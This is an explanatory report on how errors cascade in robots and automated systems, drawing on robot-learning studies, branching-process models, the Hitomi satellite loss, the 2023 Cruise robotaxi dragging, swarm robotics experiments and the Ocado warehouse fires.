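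Stiff joints had a similar effect. Extra friction left every position within reach, but at the highest setting the average success rate fell to 55 per cent. In another test, software was given the identity of the locked joint and used the other joints to bring the hand closer to its intended position. This lowered average success from 48.6 to 46.8 per cent, probably because small remaining errors and unusual arm postures still put the robot in unfamiliar situations. The evidence is mostly from simulation, but in a test on a real arm, the uncorrected model failed every attempt to move a bowl when either of two joints was locked.

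Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, studied milder mismatches between command and motion, such as those caused by wear or a change in load. Correcting the commands for the measured mismatch raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on each of two real arms, so much of the original failure seems to have come from the mismatch rather than the task.

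Errors can grow unevenly. *ContextFlow* (2026) compared two learned controllers over 50 trials of picking up and placing an object. Their paths were about equally accurate for the first 30 steps. After that, the error grew noticeably in the controller that based each action on the last. The error dipped around step 60, as the first stage of the task ended.

### When the record contains earlier errors

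Some robots use a language model to plan or track a task, and the model's input includes a record of what the robot has done so far. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors in such a record lead to more errors. The researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total.

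Even independent errors make long tasks hard. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. But in one study, models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the record's growing length or the mistakes in it. The researchers tested this by replacing the models' earlier answers with records containing a chosen share of wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Very large models were nearly perfect with a clean record but did worse with a faulty one.

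Models trained to reason at length before they answer avoided this effect, keeping the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns also helped, though this works only if the task doesn't depend on them. Telling models to recheck their earlier work was less successful. One family of models did better at first, but the checking filled up the limited amount of text they could process, and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

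Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts at simulated household tasks, which are very different from adding up numbers. They estimated that in about 48 per cent of these failures the model repeated or built on its earlier mistakes, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparable failure in a robot task. The robot had to put a can in a basket and then lift the basket. The can was in the basket by turn 2, but at turn 6 the model was working on that step again. It moved on to the basket at turn 14, drifted towards an unrelated shoe at turn 35, and ran out of turns without lifting the basket.

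### Counting follow-on errors

One number can describe how readily errors spread. The *follow-on number*, R, is the average number of further errors that one error directly causes. A first error causes R others on average, those cause R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and if R is above 1, the chain may never end.

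Mathematicians call this a *branching process*, and epidemiologists use it to describe how infections spread. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman applied it to power grids in *A Branching Process Approximation to Cascading Load-dependent System Failure* (2004). When an overloaded line disconnects, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload too. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) uses standard utility data to study how real outages spread.

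A robot's operator could estimate R from similar records. If 40 incidents involved 100 errors altogether, 40 of the errors started an incident and the other 60 followed from an earlier error. Dividing 60 by 100 gives an R of 0.6.

A robot that acts less has fewer chances to turn a wrong estimate into a wrong movement, so we assume that R is proportional to activity. The table gives the expected total for three invented values of R, and the chance that a chain never ends. The second figure assumes that the number of errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent random events.

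| R at full activity | Full activity | Half activity | Quarter activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 errors | 1.3 errors | 1.1 errors |
| 0.9 | 10 errors | 1.8 errors | 1.3 errors |
| 2.4 | No limit; 88% of chains never end | No limit; 31% of chains never end | 2.5 errors |

Halving activity reduces R from 0.9 to 0.45 and the average chain from 10 errors to about 1.8. It also halves the number of errors that start a chain, so the robot makes about one eleventh as many errors an hour. In the earlier household example, halving activity only halved the expected harm, because that calculation ignored follow-on errors.

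If R starts at 2.4, halving activity only lowers it to 1.2, so fewer chains of errors grow out of control, but some still do. The robot would have to cut its activity to less than 42 per cent of normal to bring R below 1. A moderate cut can therefore be very effective against one fault and inadequate against another, and the operator may not know R in advance.

### Where the branching model breaks down

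Reducing activity may not lower R. A battery fire, for example, spreads whether or not the robot is moving. Cutting back on cooling or monitoring could even raise R.

R can also change as a chain unfolds. On the lifting platform, the second motor failure adds more load to each surviving motor than the first did. An estimate of R from short, mild incidents could therefore be too low for severe ones. It could also be too high, because a robot has a limited number of parts and a chain must stop when nothing is left to fail. In a real robot, a chain that "never ends" is one that causes most of the possible failures.

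The basic model also treats all errors alike. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) uses a version with several types of failure. For a robot, suppose each estimating error causes an average of 1.6 movement errors, and each movement error causes an average of 0.4 estimating errors. Each estimating error then leads to 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 new estimating errors two steps later, so the chain dies out even though each estimating error causes more than one movement error. The expected total is about 7.2 errors if the chain starts with an estimating error and 3.9 if it starts with a movement error. Halving either rate would reduce the 0.64 to 0.32.

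Two errors can also share a cause, as when a hard fall breaks two joints. Counting the second break as a follow-on error would overestimate R, and slowing down after the fall wouldn't prevent it.

Finally, the model assumes that errors act separately, but two errors together may cause a problem that neither would cause alone. Errors can also spread by unexpected routes. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) finds that the pattern of influence between outages doesn't match the physical layout of the grid. Similarly, a diagram of the robot's moving parts wouldn't show that a jammed wheel can restart its computer.

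### The domino picture and its critics

Safety writers usually trace the comparison of accidents to falling dominoes to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, and his book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). In his model, a person's background led to a personal failing, then to an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, then to the accident and the injury. Removing the unsafe act or hazard would prevent the accident and the injury.

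Chemical engineers use "domino effect" in a more physical sense, for a fire or explosion in one tank that damages the next through heat, blast or flying fragments. In 1984, fires and explosions spread through a gas storage site at San Juan Ixhuatepec, near Mexico City, and killed about 500 people. The EU's 2012 Seveso III directive requires authorities to identify sites so close together that a major accident could be more likely or more serious. Engineers can calculate such effects before an accident, for example by working out how much heat from a burning tank would reach the tank next to it.

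Heinrich's kind of chain is harder to establish in advance. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents come from interactions that operators could not have understood at the time. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise his theory, such accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one quickly affects others. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. They had to interpret the readings without the knowledge of the outcome that lets an investigator pick out the one that mattered.

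Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a related criticism in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Investigators choose which events to include in a chain and where to begin it, and they can easily leave out management decisions and design assumptions. A chain of failures also can't explain accidents in which every part works as specified. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs jolted as they unfolded, its sensors registered the jolt as a landing, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, but their designers hadn't accounted for how they would interact.

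These criticisms are stronger against a single line of causes drawn after an accident than against individual links that somebody has tested. Jo and colleagues caused the first fault themselves and measured what followed, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong answers, so neither result depends on hindsight. The evidence supports the claim that one error can make another more likely, but not that every accident has one main sequence or that breaking one link will always prevent an accident.

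Perrow's account also gives a reason to slow a damaged robot down. Slower movement leaves more time between an error and its effects, so a person is more likely to understand the problem before it spreads. However, any new protective routine adds interactions. For example, the engine shutdown on Mars Polar Lander was a precaution, intended to keep the spacecraft from tipping over after landing.

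## What do the Hitomi and Cruise accidents show?

False information triggered a precaution in two later accidents, as it had on Mars Polar Lander. Investigators have documented these two in much more detail. The Japanese space telescope Hitomi broke up in March 2016, and in October 2023 a driverless taxi run by the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Neither machine had a broken part at the start, and much of the harm in both accidents came from what the machine did after the first error.

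### How a still satellite began to turn

The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by Japan's space agency, JAXA, reconstructs what happened on 26 March, when Hitomi had been in orbit for just over five weeks and was making test observations. All times are Japanese time.

To aim a telescope, the software has to know which way the satellite is facing and how fast it is turning. A gyroscope unit on Hitomi measured the rate of turn 32 times a second. Its readings had a small, nearly steady offset, called a *bias*, which causes a growing error in the computed direction. A bias of 0.01 degrees a second, for example, causes an error of 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. Hitomi also had star trackers, cameras that work out the satellite's direction from the positions of the stars. These gave fewer readings but didn't drift. The software compared the two sets of readings to estimate the gyroscope's bias,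 then subtracted it.

At about 03:22 Hitomi finished turning towards a new target, an active galaxy. Earth blocked the star tracker's view for about the next 40 minutes, and the tracker locked on to stars again at about 04:10. The software then restarted its bias estimate and gave heavy weight to the first new measurements, a setting that JAXA had chosen so that observations could resume quickly. This made the estimate jump at first. After earlier turns, steady star readings had soon brought it back down. This time the tracker lost its stars within about four minutes, probably because too few bright ones were in view. The bias estimate stopped updating and stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, although the true bias was close to zero.

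The software worked out the satellite's rotation like this:

computed rate = gyroscope reading − estimated bias

While Hitomi was still, its gyroscope read about 0. The software subtracted 21.7 from this reading and computed that the satellite was turning backwards at 21.7 degrees an hour. To cancel this rotation, it used the *reaction wheels*, heavy wheels inside the satellite that turn its body one way when they speed up the other way. It kept correcting until the gyroscope read 21.7 and the computed rate was 0, which left the satellite turning at 21.7 degrees an hour. Similarly, a balancing robot whose tilt sensor has slipped leans until the sensor reads upright.

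By 04:14 the star tracker had found its stars again, and its readings were correct. But the software rejected any star reading that differed from its own computed direction by more than 1 degree. The difference grew at 21.7 degrees an hour, so it took less than three minutes to reach that limit. After that, the software ignored the only measurement that could have corrected it. JAXA explains that the rule was there because star trackers produce occasional noise, the gyroscope was normally accurate enough to work alone for a while, and controllers on the ground could step in.

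The rotation was slower than the hour hand of a clock and did no damage in itself. That left nearly six hours to correct the problem.

### Why the Sun sensor didn't help

Hitomi also carried a sensor that measured the direction of the Sun. Its software was supposed to enter *safe hold* if the Sun was too far from its expected position. In safe hold, the satellite stops its observations, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. But the software checked the Sun's position using an angle calculated from its own estimate of the satellite's direction, instead of the sensor's measurement. The check therefore depended on the estimate it was supposed to test, and the calculated angle looked normal while the real one grew.

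The designers had a reason for this too. The sensor measured accurately only over a range of 20 degrees, and in normal use the satellite could point up to 30 degrees away from the Sun. Relying on the sensor might have caused needless safe holds and reduced the astronomers' observing time. JAXA reports that the designers also considered two other automatic triggers, one for a long run of rejected star readings and one for a Sun angle of more than 41 degrees. They adopted neither and relied on controllers on the ground instead, without properly explaining what the controllers should do.

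At the last radio contact, which ended at 10:04, the real Sun angle was about 123 degrees. At 21.7 degrees an hour, it must have passed 30 degrees at around 05:45 and 41 degrees at around 06:15. A trigger based on a real measurement would have fired hours before that contact ended.

Hitomi's designers avoided needless halts by giving up an independent check. The trade might still have been reasonable if people had been watching the satellite closely, but they weren't. Ground stations in Spain and Australia received data from Hitomi three times that morning, starting at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. The data showed that the satellite was pointing in the wrong direction, had unusual temperatures and, when in daylight, was low on power. Controllers had watched Hitomi around the clock for the first eleven days after launch, but by that morning JAXA was using the overseas stations only to measure the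 satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the rest of the data.

They also had a warning, because the star trackers had dropped back from following stars to searching for them 15 times before. The team hadn't resolved the problem and planned to adjust the tracker's settings some time after 26 March. The second tracker wasn't in use for the same reason, although JAXA notes that two trackers looking at different parts of the sky could have kept the bias estimate under control. Meanwhile, the team had moved step by step from making turns during radio contact to making turns that finished out of contact. Each step had gone well, but JAXA concludes that it was premature to operate this way with the tracker problem unsolved.

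This part of the accident strongly supports the case for cutting back. The team faced an unexplained fault and could easily have limited its consequences by putting off unmonitored turns until someone had explained it.

### How safe hold broke the satellite

Small outside forces, such as the uneven pull of gravity on a long body, constantly push a satellite round. Reaction wheels counter these forces by spinning faster, but only up to a limit. Hitomi used electromagnets called magnetic torquers to push against Earth's magnetic field so the wheels could slow down. The correct push depends on which way the satellite is facing. Because the software's estimate of that direction was wrong, the torquers stopped relieving the wheels, and momentum built up in them. At the last contact, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, and the permitted maximum was 120.

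JAXA estimates that the wheels reached their limit between 10:06 and 10:10. The software correctly detected that they could no longer control the satellite properly and switched to a safe-hold mode that uses thrusters. In this mode, Hitomi switches to backup sensors and a backup computer, slows any fast rotation, turns around each axis to find the Sun if necessary, and then spins slowly and stably with its solar panels in sunlight. The satellite was still turning at only 0.006 degrees a second, so the thrusters should easily have been able to stabilize it.

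They failed because of errors in a table of numbers that the software used to set how long each of four thrusters fired for a turn in a given direction. Every number should have been zero or positive, but those for turns in the three negative directions had minus signs. JAXA illustrates the effect with a simplified example in which a turn in the negative direction about one axis requires 100 units of firing from thrusters 2 and 4.

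| Thruster | Correct firing time | Time from the faulty table | Time after the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

To get the last column, the software subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them. This step is meant to save fuel by removing firing that would cancel itself out. Here the smallest time was −100, and subtracting −100 from zero gives 100, so thrusters 1 and 3 fired, which turns the satellite in the positive direction. If Hitomi was already spinning that way, each attempt to slow it made it spin faster, and the next attempt called for more firing. Requests for a positive turn still worked, so nothing could reverse the spin.

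The satellite broke up at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after the thrusters took over. According to JAXA's structural analysis, the long extendable bench that held some of the instruments could break off once the satellite was spinning at about 90 degrees a second, and the solar panels at about 150. Ninety degrees a second is 15,000 times Hitomi's rate before the thrusters fired. Rotational energy increases with the square of the rate, so the thrusters had multiplied it more than 200 million times. The bench and both solar panels came off, and on 28 April JAXA gave up trying to recover the satellite.

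Some of this account is inference, because no usable data reached the ground after 10:04 and the investigators couldn't play back the satellite's recorder. They reproduced the spin in simulations that used the faulty table, and the breaking point they calculated for the solar panels roughly matched what observatories saw of the wreck.

### How the faulty table went unnoticed

Hitomi's instrument bench unfolded in orbit on 28 February, which changed how the satellite's mass was distributed and so how it would respond to its thrusters. Three days earlier, JAXA and a support company had decided to recalculate the thruster table from the thrusters' actual performance. The pre-launch plans didn't include this recalculation.

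One program produced the table with minus signs for the negative directions. A second program, which prepared the table for the satellite, needed the same numbers without the signs. The operator had used both programs before but had never done this job, and didn't know to remove the signs. The programs had no manual because the developers had written them for their own use in testing.

The company had a simulator for checking new settings. One operator asked another to run it, but only verbally and without explaining that the thruster numbers had changed. Nobody verified the result, and JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had done the check. JAXA later found that neither organisation had a rule requiring a verified result before the next step.

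The faulty table had no effect for almost four weeks because Hitomi normally steered with its wheels. It first mattered when the false rotation led to the thrusters' safe hold, and any other problem that triggered that mode would probably have ended the same way. The accident was therefore not a simple chain in which each error caused the next, since the table was already wrong before the false rotation occurred.

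### The collision in San Francisco

The Cruise accident took seconds instead of hours. The investigation file that Cruise (2024) submitted to a California regulator contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

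At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A pedestrian was crossing the road ahead of them against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver later fled.

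| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.5 m) from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The car's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again in order to pull over |
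| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent thinks the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either. But Koopman points to Exponent's own calculation that the car would have stopped in time if it had started braking the moment she landed in its lane. That calculation allows no time to recognise her, so it describes the best possible reaction. Koopman also notes that the car had been accelerating while she was on the crossing in front of it. Earlier caution would have given it more time.

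The second movement is much less disputed. Exponent says an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. For a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. But it recorded a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic.

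The software located an impact from the object's last tracked position before contact. Just before this impact, the car's bodywork hid all of the pedestrian from its *lidars*, sensors that measure distance with laser light, except her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

The car also made a second error. It was already in the outermost lane, which met the requirement for a pullover, but its map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so the software treated the spot as unacceptable. If the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the first error. Exponent treats the false side impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map as a contributing factor.

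The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) with the pedestrian underneath. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them.

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, adds that the car began requesting remote guidance but moved without waiting for an answer. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian.

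Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise may have influenced the design, since its cars had often blocked traffic when they stopped. This is a guess, as the only reason the published investigation gives is the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition, a term whose safety value is disputed. If Koopman is right, Cruise's designers faced much the same pressure as Hitomi's designers, because Hitomi's astronomers didn't want to lose observing time to needless halts.

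### The wheel check and the recall

A simple check of wheel rotation ended the dragging. The car's left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and when the difference grew large enough, the software put the car in a degraded mode and stopped it. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise's definition of the mode describes a gradual one, which fits the three seconds the car took to stop.

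The check worked even though the software never recognised that a person was under the car. It needed only a measurement that didn't fit normal driving and a rule to stop the car when that happened. The pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) or a whole block, according to a remark that the investigation attributes to Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive. If the 100-foot figure is right, this crude check reduced the dragging distance by as much as four fifths. But the car moved for about four seconds before the check triggered, so staying still would have been much better.

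The day after the accident, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should take its whole fleet off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data didn't justify it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because state officials said Cruise had failed to tell them about the dragging. Two days later the company paused driverless operations everywhere.

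Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers 950 copies of the driving software. According to the report, the software could respond wrongly after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind that risked serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

By the time of the accident, Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles. If Cruise's estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5 and 39 per cent. The accident fits the higher collision rates in Cruise's estimate better than the lower ones, but a single event can't show that the estimate was wrong.

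The recall changed the collision detection software. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. In January 2024, Cruise also publicly accepted that the car had pulled forward because it wrongly detected a side impact, and that the map error had contributed.

### Acting on false information

In both accidents, a response meant to protect the machine or the people around it relied on false information and added motion before anyone had checked that information. Cruise's car pulled forward because its software had misidentified the point of impact. Hitomi's thrusters fired according to a faulty table and sped up a barely measurable rotation until it was destructive. Without these responses, both situations would still have been bad, but less severe.

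Both machines had better information available. Hitomi's star tracker was giving correct readings, and its solar panels were producing less power than they should. The Cruise car had camera images of the pedestrian's legs and a spinning wheel. The existing sensors were enough to detect that something was wrong, but both machines would have needed software that gave these signs more weight.

The two accidents differ in how the first error led to the harm. The Cruise car wrongly detected a side impact, and this led directly to the wrong manoeuvre. Hitomi wrongly detected a rotation, which drove its reaction wheels to their limit and triggered safe hold. By then the software had switched to backup equipment, but a separate mistake in the thruster table made the thrusters fire the wrong way. A rule that only stopped robots from acting on information already in doubt might have stopped the Cruise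 car, but it wouldn't have protected Hitomi from the mistake in the table, which nobody had reason to suspect. This supports limiting a robot's activity after an error, even activity that seems unrelated to the error.

Neither accident is direct evidence about physical damage. JAXA found very little chance that Hitomi's gyroscope or control computer was defective. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault in the Cruise car that could have contributed to the accident. Staff had recalibrated one of the car's cameras that morning, but Exponent found no connection. The faulty table and the mislabelled map count as faults, but no part had broken until Hitomi came apart.

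Damage can give a robot false information in the same way, as the household arm's slipped coupling did. It can also take away abilities that both these machines still had. The Cruise car's brakes worked, so it could have stayed still, but a robot with a broken brake might not be able to.

### What holding still and asking would have changed

If the Cruise car had followed a rule to stay still after any impact with a possible person, it wouldn't have dragged the pedestrian. It had already stopped in a stable position. Staying there would have blocked a lane, but emergency crews arrived within eight minutes anyway and asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed the pedestrian. The rule wouldn't have prevented the injuries from the first impact, and the published reports don't separate those from the injuries caused by the dragging. Koopman has no doubt that the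 dragging made the pedestrian's injuries much worse.

Asking for help would have been less reliable than staying still. Remote staff connected within seconds, and according to notes from Cruise's interviews, one of them could see and hear the bumps. The law firm's investigators couldn't confirm this. Yet Cruise first recorded the crash as minor, based on its remote staff's reports, and took two hours to upgrade it. A hurried operator with the same impression might have approved the pullover. Staying still until someone had located the pedestrian would have protected her even if the operator's first answer was wrong.

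Hitomi was in a harder position because, by the time safe hold began, it couldn't simply wait. Its wheels were too full to absorb outside forces, so it would have started to drift out of control. Its solar panels faced well away from the Sun, so its battery would have run down. It also couldn't get instructions from the ground, because radio contact had ended at 10:04, a few minutes before the thrusters took over, and the next planned contact with the Japanese station was at about 16:40. In hindsight, even six hours of drifting might have left more of the satellite to save, but no designer could have relied on that.

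The satellite should have held back earlier, while its wheels still had spare capacity. When the star tracker first disagreed with the computed direction, the software could have treated its own estimate as doubtful instead of assuming that the tracker was at fault. JAXA now recommends against satellites rejecting star readings for long periods.

A Sun sensor with a wide enough view could have triggered a gentler safe hold, which uses the wheels instead of the thrusters, as soon as the angle passed 30 degrees at around 05:45. By JAXA's account, this would have switched to the backup computer and cleared the false bias, after which the torquers could have unloaded the wheels' momentum normally. The faulty thruster table would still have been on board, but engineers would have had time to find it.

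Controllers reading the data at 05:49 could also have intervened, but ordering the satellite into thruster safe hold, the standard emergency response, would have set off the same spin four hours sooner. They would have needed to correct the bias or use the wheels instead. A request for help therefore improves safety only if the person who answers has a safe action to choose.

Even after the thrusters began to fire, a limit on Hitomi's spin rate could have shut them off while the satellite was still spinning far too slowly to break, much as the wheel check stopped the Cruise car. In the half hour before the breakup, the spin rate rose by an average of at least 3 degrees per second every minute. If it rose steadily, it passed 1 degree per second within about 20 seconds. That is four times the intended rate in safe hold, but only about a ninetieth of the rate at which the first part could break.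 JAXA's report mentions no limit on the spin rate that would have shut off the thrusters.

### How typical are they?

Both accidents are well known because they were serious enough to justify long investigations. A safe hold that works, or a pullover that ends without incident, rarely leads to a public report. These two cases therefore show how a protective response can make matters worse, but not how often it does.

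Pujari and colleagues modelled 240 safe-mode shutdowns of spacecraft. The spacecraft recovered quickly on average, which suggests that safe mode usually works and that Hitomi was an exception.

The records still don't give a failure rate, because the study was about how often shutdowns happen and how long they last. Even if all 240 shutdowns had ended in recovery, the true loss rate could still be 1 in 80. If the shutdowns were independent, that rate would produce 240 recoveries in a row about 5 per cent of the time. It might be an acceptable rate for a satellite with no other way to survive a serious fault, but it would be alarming for a response that thousands of household robots used every week.

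There isn't even a count of this kind for the Cruise car. The recall estimates how often the same error could recur per mile, but not how many pullovers after a collision were harmless or moved the car out of danger. Comparing pulling over with staying still would require those figures and the number of stationary cars that other vehicles later hit.

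## How does one faulty robot affect a group or a whole site?

Hitomi and the Cruise car each made their own situation worse. When robots work together, healthy robots can also spread a problem by responding to a faulty one, as experiments with robot swarms show. A swarm is a group of simple robots with no leader, in which each robot reacts only to what it senses nearby and to signals from its neighbours. Researchers have often assumed that swarms cope well with breakdowns because any robot can replace any other.

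### A stalled robot that keeps signalling

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examined how faults in one or a few robots would affect a swarm designed to surround a target, such as an oil spill. To stay together, each robot broadcasts to its neighbours by radio and turns back when it loses contact with too many of them. The paper checked six faults, from dead motors to a total loss of power, against five things the swarm has to do, such as staying together and moving towards a beacon.

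Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, 9 had minor effects and 6 had serious effects. In all the serious cases, a robot couldn't travel, but its neighbours still treated it as part of the group. Because they stayed close to it, it held the swarm back. A robot that lost all power was the least harmful, because the others steered round it.

That analysis was mostly reasoning, with some support from simulations. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the idea on ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The swarm had to reach an infrared beacon, although no single robot could tell the beacon's direction. Each robot steered away from any neighbour that came too close, and turned towards the middle of the group if it had not needed to avoid a neighbour for 2.5 seconds. Robots that could see the beacon kept slightly more distance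 from their neighbours than those in shadow, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon as long as at least five robots were working.

The researchers then made one or two robots fail, either completely or only in the motors. A robot with failed motors still flashed the infrared signal that attracted its neighbours. The table gives the average time the rest of the swarm took to get clear of the failed robots, over ten runs of each kind.

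| Fault | Time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failed robot caused no delay | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One completely dead robot added 59 seconds to the baseline time, while one with only its motors dead added 551 seconds. The larger increase is almost certainly not due to chance, but the smaller one could be, because times varied so much between runs.

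Two motor failures stopped the swarm altogether in four of ten runs, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones. These results are less encouraging than the one trial Winfield (2008) had earlier described on his blog, in which the eight working robots eventually pulled free of two with failed motors. Winfield took that trial as evidence of very high fault tolerance.

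This is direct evidence for withdrawing a damaged robot from interaction. Neither the dead robot nor the robot with dead motors could move, so the extra delay came from the signals that the robot with dead motors was still exchanging with its neighbours. If it switched off its signal, its neighbours would treat it as an obstacle, and most of the delay should disappear. Bjerknes and Winfield didn't test this remedy, but their comparison comes close to doing so.

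A damaged robot should usually stop moving as well as go silent. In Winfield and Nembrini's analysis, a robot whose radio fails while its wheels still work wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle. But shutting a robot down completely can deprive the swarm of a useful relay, since a robot with dead motors can still pass messages between the others while the swarm is staying in one place.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

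A larger swarm takes longer to get clear of a broken robot because it is wider and slower, so it may not be more reliable, even though it has more spare robots. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, a swarm of N robots has a width proportional to √N and a speed proportional to 1/√N, so the time to get clear is proportional to N, at about 88 seconds per robot.

More robots also means more failures during that time. In the model, each robot runs for an average of 8 hours before it fails. Ten robots need about 15 minutes to get clear, during which an average of 0.3 fail. Forty robots need nearly an hour, during which about 4.6 fail. Based on the experiments, the model also assumes that a swarm can cope only if no more than a tenth of its robots have failed, which is four out of forty. A swarm of forty is therefore only about 50 per cent reliable.

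The exact numbers are uncertain because the experiments used only ten robots and the model assumes every failure is of the worst kind. In the model, though, spare robots can't replace containment. If faulty robots hold back healthy ones, adding robots eventually adds failures faster than the swarm can break free of them. Both papers suggest giving swarms something like an immune response, in which healthy robots recognise a faulty neighbour and isolate it.

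### The fire at Andover

Two fires at warehouses run by Ocado, a British online grocery company, show how a local fault can affect a whole site. Ocado's robots drive across the top of large storage grids and pick goods from below. The warehouse at Andover, in southern England, had two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high.

According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), the Ocado fire began at 01:41 on 5 February 2019, when an electric arc formed while a robot was charging. Euronews (2019) reports that Ocado, its insurers and the fire service traced the fire to an electrical fault in a battery charging unit, which set the robot's plastic lid alight. The first fault was therefore in the charger, and the robot may have been working normally until then.

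Several safeguards then failed. The smoke detection system didn't detect the fire. An engineer saw it at 02:15, and staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff switched them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. When they realised it was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service, about an hour after the fire had started.

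Firefighters couldn't reach the source of the fire because the building's grids were densely packed and not designed for people to enter. The grids also lacked the forklift aisles that separate racks in a traditional warehouse.

Shortly before 1 pm, Ocado Group told investors in *Incident at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) that all relevant safety measures had gone as planned. The next morning, its *Incident continued at Andover CFC* (2019) reported that the fire "was not contained as we believed" and that part of the roof had collapsed overnight. The fire lasted four days and destroyed the warehouse, but nobody was injured. BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that the fire cost Ocado £100 million and that the company planned to cut 400 jobs.

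The late call and the switched-off sprinklers contributed to the fire's growth, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019). The authority concludes that, given those factors, firefighters could not have saved the building. This does not establish whether an earlier call would have saved it.

### The fire at Erith

After the Andover fire, Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots and added smoke detectors, Euronews reports. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots on the grid. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) described the cause as still under investigation the day after the fire.

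The sprinklers came on, and about 800 staff left before the fire brigade arrived. Around 100 firefighters attended the fire, which the brigade called deep-seated, and it took more than 13 hours to bring under control. The fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid.

| | Andover, 2019 | Erith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First known fault | Electrical fault in a charging unit | Collision between three robots, according to Ocado |
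| Sprinklers | Came on after 45 minutes, then staff switched them off for 5 minutes | Came on |
| Physical damage | Whole building | Less than 1 per cent of the grid |
| Injuries | None | None |
| Reported cost | £100 million | About £20 million, of which insurance was expected to cover half |

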